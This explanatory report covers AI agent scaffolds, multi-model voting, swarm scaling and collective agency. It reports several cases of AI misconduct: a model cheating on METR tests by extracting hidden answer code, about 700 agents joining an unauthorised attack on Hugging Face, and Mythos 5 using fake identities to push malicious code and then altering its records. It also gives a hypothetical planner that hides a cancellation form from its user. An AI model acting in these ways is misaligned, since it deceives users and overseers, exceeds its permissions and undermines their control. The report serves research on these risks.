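A comparison with the example grids will catch a mistake however often the model makes it, unlike AutoGPT's judging calls. But somebody has to supply the check. Chollet and colleagues observed that the loops of 2025 each worked in one domain, and that the model still had to know enough about the subject. A trip-booking system could check a total against a budget this way, but it couldn't check whether the couple would enjoy Lisbon.

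Chollet and colleagues expected AI companies to build general versions of these loops into their products. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, far above Gemini's score with Poetiq's help less than a year earlier. At least for puzzles like these, that result fits both their expectation and Brown's forecast that training would make scaffolds unnecessary.

### Where elaborate scaffolds gained little

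METR (2026) found in February that companies' coding scaffolds, which they put a lot of work into, did not beat simple ones.

METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take an action, shows it the result and repeats. A more complicated one, Triframe, prompts the model for advice before each step, generates several possible actions, uses other model calls to rate them and carries out the one rated highest. METR compared these with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial products with much longer instructions that each company tuned for its own models.

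To test whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Some of the failures came from testing products in the wrong setting. People who use Claude Code and Codex mostly check in on the work, but METR's tests run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though nobody was there to reply. Opus in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

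The comparison covered only two models, and METR acknowledges that its versions of the commercial scaffolds were somewhat unpolished. Giving Opus four times the token budget in Claude Code barely changed the result, so too little computation probably doesn't explain the lack of major improvement. METR also saw no major improvement in earlier, smaller tests.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. However, the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The choice of scaffold can therefore greatly affect how much a programmer pays and how long they wait, even when the success rate doesn't change.

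A broader test found larger effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five recent models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, but that of GPT-5.5 by only 6. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the most capable Claude model gained the most from structured scaffolds on those questions.

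The 28-point gap leaves out runs that crashed because of a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Some of the gap may also come from the plain scaffold having a different web tool from the other two. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a separate planning step may help such a model more than one that already plans before it replies.

METR's result and the ARC-AGI-3 scores can be reconciled by looking at how the scaffolds differed. All of METR's scaffolds gave the model suitable tools and let it build on the results of its earlier actions. With these in place, extra planners and raters added little. The standard scaffold in ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, left out most of the record the model needed.

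As models improve, they also seem to need less software that interprets the world for them and to benefit more from a place to store notes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, whereas earlier Claude models had needed complicated helper software. In another game, Slay the Spire, a file for storing notes improved Fable 5's play three times more than it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

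### How much a test can miss

A scaffold helps most when it supplies something the task requires and the model can't produce by itself. The trip booker needs a flight search, a player of unfamiliar games needs a record of what happened, and a puzzle solver benefits from a check that doesn't make the same mistakes it does. Once a system has these, further refinements to the control software usually raise the success rate only slightly, at least in programming, though they may save a lot of money.

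A test that leaves out tools, memory or control software can miss most of what a model can do with them. At the low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard scaffold and 98.0% in its provider's scaffold on the same games. The first score is well below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. In the provider's scaffold, at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

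That gap does not carry over to other work. ARC Prize stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and it declined to call Astra an AGI, although a public dispute followed. No comparable result shows that a model that fails most freelance projects would complete them if it had a better memory. METR found that no AI-designed evaluation was useful, which suggests that some weaknesses are in judgement, and a file of notes is unlikely to fix those.

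A score can also be too high because the model cheated. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs, and METR thinks the instructions in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. A tester who keeps trying scaffolds until the score goes up may therefore have found one that leads the model to cheat more.

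Developers have good reason to find the best scaffold for their own models, since they sell the result. Tests are more likely to underestimate a model's ability when an outside tester uses one generic scaffold, or when somebody invents a better one after release. To allow for later inventions, Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, with developers applying protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. But the size of the buffer is hard to choose, because changing the scaffold moves success by at most 8 points in programming and by as much as 80 in an unfamiliar game.

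## How much combining many models adds

Most of the scaffolds in the ARC-AGI-3 comparisons were built around a single model, but a developer can also call many copies of a model, or several different models. The developer can have them all do the same step and compare their answers to find mistakes, which works only if they make different mistakes. The developer can also give each one a different part of the job, but this helps only if each part requires little of the information used in the others.

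### Errors over a thousand steps

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time. Its chance of finishing is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 0.004%. Now let three copies do every step, and let the system accept the answer that at least two of them give. If the copies err independently, the chance that two or three of them are wrong on the same step is

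$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.000298$$

where the 3 counts the possible pairs of wrong copies. The chance of finishing the whole task is then

$$(1 - 0.000298)^{1000} \approx 0.74$$

Three times as many calls have turned a chance of about 1 in 23,000 into one of about 3 in 4.

The result changes completely if the copies share some of their errors. Suppose that a fifth of each copy's mistakes are ones that all the copies make together. On 0.2% of steps every copy then gives the same wrong answer, and the vote confirms it. Even with a million copies, the chance of finishing cannot exceed

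$$0.998^{1000} \approx 0.14$$

Voting among three copies reaches about 11%, which is already close to the limit of what voting can achieve. Halving the shared errors would raise that limit to 37%, a far larger gain than adding voters would bring.

Independent errors come from the randomness in how software picks each token. Running the model again doesn't remove shared errors, which come from things the copies have in common, such as an ambiguous instruction or a false belief from training.

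### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this arithmetic to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. The leading reasoning models of the time could usually write out the solution for five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves. Beyond that, their success rate fell to zero.

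The system that Meyerson and colleagues built, called MAKER, gives every move to a separate call. The call receives the current position, returns one move and the position that results, and is then finished. MAKER doesn't stop at three votes. It keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with each other, the right one wins with probability

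$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With a 1% error rate, requiring a lead of three votes still allows about one mistake in a million moves, so the chance of completing the puzzle is only 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. A four-vote lead takes a little over four calls per move on average, because the first four answers usually agree.

MAKER also discards any reply with formatting mistakes, on the theory that a model that garbles the format has probably garbled the reasoning too. This is partly meant to guard against errors that copies of a model share. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move, and it needed only fairly small models with no special training in reasoning.

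Each of these calls is about as far from being an agent as a language model can get, yet together they did something that no single call could do. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well. It had already been divided into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find good divisions for itself. The next call needs no information about earlier moves beyond the current position of the disks. Each answer is short enough for a program to compare it exactly with the others. At every position, no wrong move was more likely than the right one. If an illegal move had been the most likely answer at even one position, more votes would have made failure more certain.

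The size of the pieces also matters. At the same error rate, a call that had to make 69 moves in a row would get them all right less than half the time, so the formula would no longer guarantee that the right answer wins.

A short ordinary program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test whether a system can carry out a very long procedure reliably. Their system did, but the procedure was already known. In a scientific or commercial project, working out the procedure is much of the difficulty.

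### Thirty agents that count as two

How much voting helps elsewhere depends on how independent the voters are. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to measure this. Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing 30 members of one family tells a pollster less than interviewing 30 strangers. If the answers of $N$ agents have an average correlation of $\rho$, the team holds as much evidence as

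$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With no correlation, 30 agents count as 30. The copies that shared a fifth of their errors had a correlation of about 0.2. At that level, 30 agents count as 4.4, and a team of any size counts as less than five.

In the main experiment, up to 30 copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered hard multiple-choice questions and math word problems. Each copy answered alone, then saw the other copies' answers and revised its own in two more rounds. After this debate, 30 copies counted as about 1.2 independent agents on the multiple-choice questions and about 1.8 on the math problems.

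Debate raised the mathematics scores from about 10% to more than 26%. To find out why, Bertalanič and Fortuna had copies in other teams revise their answers without seeing each other's. In some teams each copy saw only its own earlier answer, and in others it saw answers to unrelated questions. Copies that saw their own answers gained 18.2 points, compared with 16.4 for debate. The benefit therefore came from having another try. Seeing other copies' answers added no improvement that the experiment could detect, but it did make the answers more alike. Without debate, 30 copies counted as about six on the mathematics.

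Stronger models agreed even more. In one multiple-choice test, the ceiling on a team's effective size was barely above one with a version of Qwen more than four times as large. This overstates the problem, because the main measure counts how many different answers a team gives, and a team that is always right gives only one. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether the copies succeeded and failed on the same questions, and by that measure too, a team's effective size soon stopped growing.

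Only mixing different models raised the limit. Teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models counted as about 1.8 agents on multiple choice and 2.9 on mathematics. This gives some support to Tomašev and colleagues, who expect varied agents to make up for each other's weaknesses, but the gain from using three companies' models was still small. Most of the models were small by 2026 standards, and every agent in a team had the same job. The experiment shows how little identical voters can add, but it doesn't test what happens when agents do different work.

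### What can be split

Factored cognition is the idea that hard thinking might be split into small pieces, each done by a worker who sees little of the rest. The research nonprofit Ought worked on it in the late 2010s and tested it with people, who each had a few minutes with a fragment of a larger problem. A language model called once is this kind of worker. If most hard thinking can be split this way, non-agentic models could do most of it, given a good enough system for handing out the pieces.

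How much combining models adds depends largely on how much information each model has to pass to the next. In the Towers of Hanoi, it is the position of 20 disks. In a legal case, it could be nearly everything the earlier models read, because a detail that looked trivial at first may later decide the case. A summary usually leaves out much of what its writer knew about the case.

*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a small version of this problem, using a classic experiment from social psychology. Four agents had to reach a decision together. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one or a few of them knew the facts that pointed to the right one. With most of the models tested, the group settled on the right option after discussion only between 17% and 36% of the time. One agent that had all the facts almost always got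 it right.

Splitting the facts had therefore turned an easy problem into one that most groups failed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the exception, at about 85%, and Azhar and Warren don't know why. The others might do better if every agent had to list all its facts before any of them argued, because the group would then have the same list as the single agent. But that undoes the split, which isn't possible when the facts fill more text than one model can take in.

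The order of the steps also limits how much time dividing a task can save. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, represents a task as a graph in which each step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. The trip booker can search for flights and hotels at the same time, but it must finish both searches before it adds up the bill. If a task has 100 steps of equal length, and 20 of them must follow one another, even unlimited agents can finish it at most five times as fast as one. The Towers of Hanoi is a single chain of more than a million steps, so dividing it among many calls makes the result more reliable but saves no time.

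Some tasks don't have a fixed graph. In the tasks Chai simulates, such as searching for a good way to train a model, each finished step opens up new ones. He scores such a search both by the share of steps finished and by the best result found. Someone who needs only one good result may care little about the share of steps finished.

### Teams and single agents with the same budget

A team of agents often beats one agent simply because it does more computing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, covering 260 combinations of model, team and task set.

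The tests covered four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without checking them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that handed out work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let the workers message each other. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

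| Tasks | Single agent's success | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

The average change was −0.3%, but the effect depended heavily on the task. In the financial analyses, the team did better than a single agent with the same tools. One agent could read regulatory news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations, while an orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to search these sources one after another and ran out of budget before it had explored any of them in depth. This task closely resembles the example that Tomašev and colleagues use for their patchwork.

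Coordination can hinder a team, as crafting in Minecraft shows. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everybody could already see, and a third did the crafting. The messages between them used up the token budget. Across all the tasks, a single agent took about 7 turns and a centralised team about 28, with an average budget of 4,800 tokens in either case. The single agent therefore had roughly 670 tokens per turn, and the team had 170.

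Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, and it held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set they checked for software and command-line work. However, after allowing for the small number of task types (six), they describe the statistical term behind the threshold as a pattern and not a confirmed effect, so the exact figure of 45% deserves little weight.

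Kim and colleagues found that independent teams failed about 63% of the time and single agents about 53%, an increase of about a fifth. They also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The larger figure, which Imas and colleagues repeat as evidence that uncoordinated agents make errors spread, is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues calculated it from the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks the agents failed.

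The widely cited failure rates in *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), between 41% and 87% on the tasks examined, have a similar weakness. They don't show that using a team caused the failures unless we know how a single agent did on the same tasks. Imas and colleagues attribute the failures to agents working at cross purposes, losing information when handing over work, and checking results badly. But according to Kim and colleagues, the paper's categories of failure also include badly specified tasks, which would trouble a single agent too.

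On the web research tasks, centralised teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, the team with the weak orchestrator even beat a team made up entirely of strong models, 42% to 32%. This is some evidence that a patchwork doesn't need a brilliant orchestrator, but in web research the orchestrator mostly has to say what to look for, which is much easier than recognising what kind of problem it faces in every field.

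The strongest models in these experiments were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and the largest teams had nine agents. Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, had expected people to need a long time to learn how to organise agents, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he says that he was wrong and that models have learned to do it themselves. This is one user's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with OpenAI's decision to train its agents to work together and with the high score of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test. The penalties in the table may therefore be smaller for current models. The reasons for them should last longer, since newer models still can't work in parallel on steps that must be done in order.

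### Paying for speed

Equal budgets are the right test of whether teamwork itself adds anything. But a company in a hurry can simply spend more. In a post called *Swarm scaling*, published in September 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated what the extra spending buys. He treats a swarm, a large group of agents working on one task, as a way of using more computing power to answer a question. If each of $N$ agents uses a certain number of tokens, the swarm performs as well as one agent that uses

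$$N^{\lambda}$$

times as many. If nothing went to waste, $\lambda$ would be 1. Imas and colleagues cite Ord's measurements as lying between 0.48 and 0.68. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes what this means in practice. Ten times as many agents are worth only three to five times as many tokens, and the shortfall grows with the size of the swarm. Economists call the same effect in human research "stepping on toes".

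In Ord's example, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well, which about doubles the price. Each of the four used only half as many tokens as the single agent, so by running at the same time they could in theory finish in half the time.

Brown credits OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result mostly to the strength of the model. One agent would need a century to produce as many tokens as the 10,000 agents did in 88 hours, but it wouldn't need that many if much of a swarm's work is redundant. At Ord's exponents, 10,000 agents work between 83 and 525 times as fast as one, so a single agent might have finished in somewhere between ten months and five years. This estimate extrapolates a trend a long way and assumes that one agent could stay productive for years, which nobody has shown. Still, it suggests that much of what a swarm achieves may be within the ability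 of a single member given more time.

Imas and colleagues note that Ord's exponents leave out the economic value of getting a result sooner, which can be large, so the exponents probably understate what a swarm is worth. Ord had hoped they would be lower, because swarms that work this well could make it more likely that AI research done by AI speeds up out of control.

### A coder and a writer

Voting teams and swarms mostly consist of copies that are good and bad at the same things. The model of firms that Imas and colleagues built shows what can happen when the members differ. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores 1 and 9, and the work requires both skills. They measure competence with the harmonic mean, which gives a low result if either skill is weak:

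$$\frac{2}{1/9 + 1/1} = 1.8$$

The writer's competence is also 1.8. In a team with equal numbers of coders and writers, the average score is 5 for each skill, so the team's competence is

$$\frac{2}{1/5 + 1/5} = 5$$

The team outscores each of its members, none of which scores above 1.8 alone. This is small-scale evidence for a patchwork, and it meets Li and colleagues' condition that a group should do better than its best member.

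The gain disappears if all the team members have the same skills. A team of six coders still has a competence of 1.8. Combining copies of one AI model brings no gain either, even when different prompts make them "specialists". A single model that scored 6 on both skills would have a higher competence than the mixed team.

Competence isn't the only thing that matters in the model. Output per worker also depends on the number of workers, $m$, and on their average coordination, $c$, meaning how well they work with others. If $L$ is the team's competence, each worker produces

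$$L \, e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \, (1+m)^{c-1}$$

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which soon levels off. The last factor is the net cost of keeping up with colleagues, which goes on growing as long as $c$ is below 1. Output per worker is highest where another worker adds as much to the gain as to the cost:

$$\frac{1.75}{(1+m)^2} = \frac{1-c}{1+m}$$

Solving for $m$ gives the formula for the best size, $1.75/(1-c) - 1$.

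A worker can do badly when tested alone and still be valuable to a team. The example includes coordinators, who score only 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. Working alone, a coordinator produces about 2.3 units, the least of anyone. Adding one to a balanced team of six raises the team's output by about 8 units, because she makes the others more productive. A company that chose the parts of its system by testing each one alone would leave out the coordinator.

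For a large team, total output grows roughly in proportion to $m^c$, so Imas and colleagues read Ord's exponents as estimates of $c$, AI's coordination. If coordination is between 0.48 and 0.68, the formula gives a best size of only two to four agents. Kim and colleagues also found that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each one too little for reasoning. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the 1.75 in the formula is an invented number. A swarm of 10,000 agents is far above the best size on this measure, so it makes sense only for a customer who cares more about speed than cost.

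### A tipping point that single-agent tests would miss

Copies of an AI might one day coordinate better than people can. Imas and colleagues point out that the copies can pass each other complete files and records of their work, whereas people have to summarise, and that the copies needn't have careers of their own to protect. If coordination rose above 1, output per worker would keep growing with the size of the team, and one giant firm could undercut all the others in a large enough market.

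Imas and colleagues warn that an advance in coordination "too small to register on any benchmark" could reorganise an economy close to this line. In their formula, if coordination rises from 0.99 to 1.01 and nothing else changes, output per worker in a team of $m$ rises by a factor of $(1+m)^{0.02}$. That is 1.4% for a worker alone and 4% in a team of six, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. But the best team size jumps from 174 to as large as the market allows.

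The jump in how work is organised needn't bring a jump in total output. Before the change, a company could already run thousands of separate teams of 174, with each worker producing about $5.4L$. After it, each member of a single team of a million would produce about $6.6L$. For work that divides into many small projects, such as answering customers' questions, that is a gain of about a fifth. The gain could be much greater for one large problem that separate teams can't divide between them, although the model doesn't cover that case.

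Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios follow from their model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition between AI companies and limits on capacity to prevent one firm from taking over in practice. The tipping point in their model concerns the structure of an economy, and they don't claim that general intelligence would appear at that point.

The model also leaves out shared errors. It treats perfect understanding between workers only as an advantage, but the copies that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested agreed so closely that 30 of them held barely more information than one. A million copies that pass on their work without loss would also pass on the same mistakes, unless something outside them, such as a proof checker, could catch them.

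Ord's exponents are well below 1, so it isn't clear that the line is close. But coordination can change quickly when companies train for it, and agents don't always coordinate on the task that people set. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, after setting up a message board that nobody had given them. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents weren't doing their assigned work, but the attack also shows that hundreds of agents could act together without an organiser.

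To detect a change early, Imas and colleagues want benchmarks to run increasing numbers of identical copies of a model, each with the same computing power, and record how fast total output grows. The teams would have to be large, because under the researchers' formula, raising the exponent from 0.99 to 1.01 increases output by only 4% in a team of six, but by 20% in a team of 10,000.

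## Whether a system of non-agentic parts can come to act as an agent

OpenAI had trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to pursue goals, so it isn't very surprising that they pursued one together. A system whose parts pursue no goals is a harder case. A small example shows that such a system can still act as an agent, and that the software joining its parts can be very simple.

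### Two models and a rule

Suppose one language model writes some plans for the Lisbon trip. A second model reads each plan and answers a single question: if somebody carries this out, how likely are both travellers to spend three nights in Lisbon in May for no more than €900? Waiting for a last-minute deal gets 0.2. Booking Friday flights now and a hotel later gets 0.5, and booking everything today with Thursday flights gets 0.9. A line of ordinary code picks the plan with the highest number, and more code carries it out. If $G$ is the stated outcome and $a$ is a plan, the system chooses

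$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(G \mid a)$$

which is how a textbook would describe a planner whose only goal is $G$.

Neither model has the goal of getting anyone to Lisbon. The proposer would write plans for any trip, and the predictor does its job equally well by answering 0.2 or 0.9, as long as the answer is accurate. The code only compares the numbers and picks the plan with the highest. If a programmer changes it to pick the plan with the lowest, the same two models become part of a system that works to prevent the holiday.

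One round of this is only planning. But if the Thursday fare sells out, the program can add that news to both prompts and run again. If the chances are now 0.2, 0.6 and 0.05, the system switches to Friday. It is then choosing actions over many steps and responding to their results, as an agent does.

The system plans better when the proposer writes more plans. If the predicted chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of three would average 0.75 and the highest of 99 would average 0.99. However, picking the highest also favours plans whose chances the predictor has overestimated, so the chosen plan's predicted chance will tend to be too high even if the predictor's errors cancel out on average.

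The programmer in this example put the agency in by hand, by writing a rule that maximises something. The example therefore shows that an agent need not have an agent among its parts, so somebody who inspected each part for goals could find none, but not that such a system is likely to arise by accident. An accident would probably take several people. At a travel company, one team might build a tool that drafts offers, another a sales forecast, and a third a tool that ranks the drafts by forecast so that a manager can approve the best ones. The manager might then tire of approving offers by hand and turn on automatic approval.

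### A proof for a similar system

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove a related result about actor-critic learning, a standard way of training AI systems. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training scores the critic on how close its prediction is to the true reward and the actor on the critic's prediction, so neither is scored on how large the true reward is. A common method for inferring incentives from a diagram of the system implies that neither part has a reason to influence the world to get more reward, but the two together do influence the world to get more reward.

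To explain this, Jørgensen and colleagues replace the pair with a single agent that maximises reward. They prove that this simpler model still makes correct predictions, even about the effects of intervening on the system. For them, a group is an agent if treating it as one rational, goal-directed thing successfully predicts what it does.

That test alone is too easy to pass. If the score is the same whatever happens, a stone achieves the best possible score, so it would count as an agent with no preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of acting changes when some other part of the world works differently. They also prove that a whole cannot be a non-trivial agent if all its parts have fixed ways of working, provided that the description of the whole keeps all the information the parts act on.

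By this definition, the Lisbon planner does not count as a non-trivial agent. Its two frozen models and fixed rule respond to every sold-out fare, but always by the same procedure. If an airline began to cancel half its Thursday flights and nobody gave the predictor this information, the system would keep choosing Thursday. It could become a non-trivial agent if somebody kept retraining the predictor on what happened.

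The stricter definition is useful because the two systems would respond differently to people who tried to restrain them. A frozen planner can get around only obstacles that appear in its prompt and that its models can already handle, while a planner that somebody keeps retraining can adapt to new obstacles.

### Keeping a goal and protecting it

The Lisbon planner's goal is a sentence in a file, and it lasts as long as the file exists and some program keeps starting the next round. If somebody deletes the sentence, the predictor has no outcome to assess and the system stops pursuing the goal. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes a single language model as a static artefact that becomes agentic when it is given memory, tools and the ability to start actions unprompted. A timer that runs every morning can supply the last of these.

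Whether the system would resist the deletion is a separate question. Suppose the user writes that she may cancel. A plan that sends her the cancellation form has a 0.7 chance of getting her to Lisbon, and one that doesn't has a 0.9 chance. The rule picks the second plan, although no part of the system has any stake in the trip. Researchers call avoiding the cancellation an instrumental goal, one that nobody programmed but that helps the system reach its stated goal.

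If the outcome is worded as "the couple travels, or the user cancels", hiding the form no longer helps. The rule can also pick the bad plan only if the proposer writes it, which is more likely with 99 plans than with three. The system could protect its goal file only if its tools could reach the file and its predictor predicted that deleting it would end the project.

Instrumental goals occur in practice. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites a case that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed after testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. To complete a cybersecurity task, the model invented several identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence, and it comes from a model that works as an agent, so we can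 infer little from it about how often a planner made of two predictors would do the same.

### Where a goal can come from

In the Lisbon example, a person wrote the goal. Anyone with access to the file can read and change it, which makes this the easiest kind of goal to check. In a larger system, another model may write the goal, because an orchestrator's instructions are goals for its workers.

A model can also imitate a goal from the text it learned from. The proposer learned to write plans from people who had their own aims. If its prompt resembles a memo from an aggressive sales team, its plans may include an airport transfer that nobody requested. The goal of selling more isn't written in the file, though it may be visible in the plans. It can also disappear on the next call if the prompt resembles a different kind of text.

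The third source is selection on results. The travel company might try 50 versions of its prompts and rules each month, keep whichever brings in the most money, and make 50 variations on that one. After a year the system might reliably hide the cancellation form, even though nobody gave it that aim or retrained either model. Removing that version wouldn't help for long, because the next month's selection would favour another like it. Drexler had this kind of selection in mind when he called for research on how strategic behaviour could evolve in systems that are nominally not agents.

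A goal that comes from selection is the hardest kind to detect by inspecting the components, because the models pass the same tests as before and the instructions may look harmless. The evidence is in how the whole system behaves across many customers and in which versions the company kept.

### Firms, courts and other group agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a suitably organised group of people, such as a firm or a court, can be an agent in its own right. As Fourie explains, List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List applies this definition to groups literally, and thinks we can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as goal-directed.

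An old puzzle about courts, central to List and Pettit's account, shows why a group's view can differ from its members' views. The same puzzle can arise when three models check a hotel. The system should book it only if the street is quiet and the price is within budget.

| | Quiet street? | Within budget? | Book it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
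| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other, so the software needs a way to settle the conflict. If it takes the majority answer on each of the two conditions and then applies the booking rule, it will book a hotel that two of its three models would reject. Nobody could have predicted the booking from the models' answers to the last question alone.

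Tomašev and colleagues apply this account to their patchwork AGI. They expect AI agents to form group agents as people form corporations, and say these groups may have representational and motivational states distinct from those of their members. They distinguish this from a market, where agents follow their own incentives and prices coordinate them. A fully automated firm would be a group agent, while an economy of AI agents might be highly capable without having a goal of its own.

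The members in both accounts are already agents, so neither account was meant to show that agency can arise from non-agentic parts. But List's definition of an agent doesn't require its parts to be agents. The Lisbon planner has a record of fares, a sentence describing what it should bring about, and tools, and these seem to be enough to meet the definition.

Critics would deny that this amounts to real agency. Fourie reports the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's objection that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. In his view, only individuals with conscious minds have real intentions, and a group has only "as if" intentions. Another school ties agency to life. It holds that an agent must draw its own boundary, have needs that set its own standards of success, and actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings. Two members of this school conclude that current language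 models are not agents, and the Lisbon planner would fail to qualify as an agent for the same reasons.

These objections matter more for assigning blame than for predicting what the system will do. If Velasquez is right, nobody should hold the planner morally responsible for hiding the form, but the planner will still hide it. Fourie points out that the law already separates the two matters, since a corporation can sign contracts and be sued whether or not it is a moral agent.

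How agent-like a group is also depends on how it combines its members' views, even when the members are similar. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers then altered the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the prediction error by 89% when the middle vote decided, and by 95% under a scheme that charges voters for their effect on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9% worse than the baseline. The countries were artificial and deliberately simple, but the method could in principle measure how agent-like an assembled AI system is.

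### Ten guessers and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether copies of a language model could form something between a crowd and a group agent. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 played a game in which each guessed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies couldn't communicate, and they weren't told the size of the group or the others' guesses. After each round, the only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low.

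Players who all respond the same way overshoot the target. If the target is 500 and all ten players say 40, the total is 400. If they all then say 60, the total is 600, and the group can swing back and forth indefinitely. The group does better if some players change their numbers while others keep theirs. Groups of people reliably solve the game by settling into these roles.

Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The first included only the rules. The second added a persona for each copy, with a name, an occupation and personal values. In the third, Riedl also told each copy to think about what other agents might do.

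To find out whether a group was more than ten separate players, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several sources provide together and none provides alone. If a light is on whenever two switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down, then knowing one switch tells you nothing about the light, while knowing both tells you everything. For each pair of players, Riedl split the information that their current guesses $X_i$ and $X_j$ carry about their next guesses $T$ into four parts:

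$$I(X_i, X_j; T) = U_i + U_j + R + S$$

Here $U_i$ and $U_j$ are what only one of the players reveals, $R$ is what either reveals, and $S$ is the synergy.

Synergy was above zero with all three prompts, but copies with personas settled into more distinct roles, and the extra instruction made those roles more distinct still. One copy justified its opening guess by citing its experience of corralling cattle, a small example of imitation from text. The guesses of any three players carried reliable information about the group's next error only in groups given the extra instruction. Riedl describes those groups as integrated, goal-directed units.

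The three kinds of group solved the puzzle about equally often, so the more integrated ones didn't clearly perform better. In another of Riedl's tests for emergence, only about 3.5% of individual groups gave a significant result, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The case for emergence therefore rests on statistics pooled over hundreds of groups. Synergy was associated with success only when the players also shared a good deal of overlapping information, which Riedl takes as a sign that they were aiming at the same thing.

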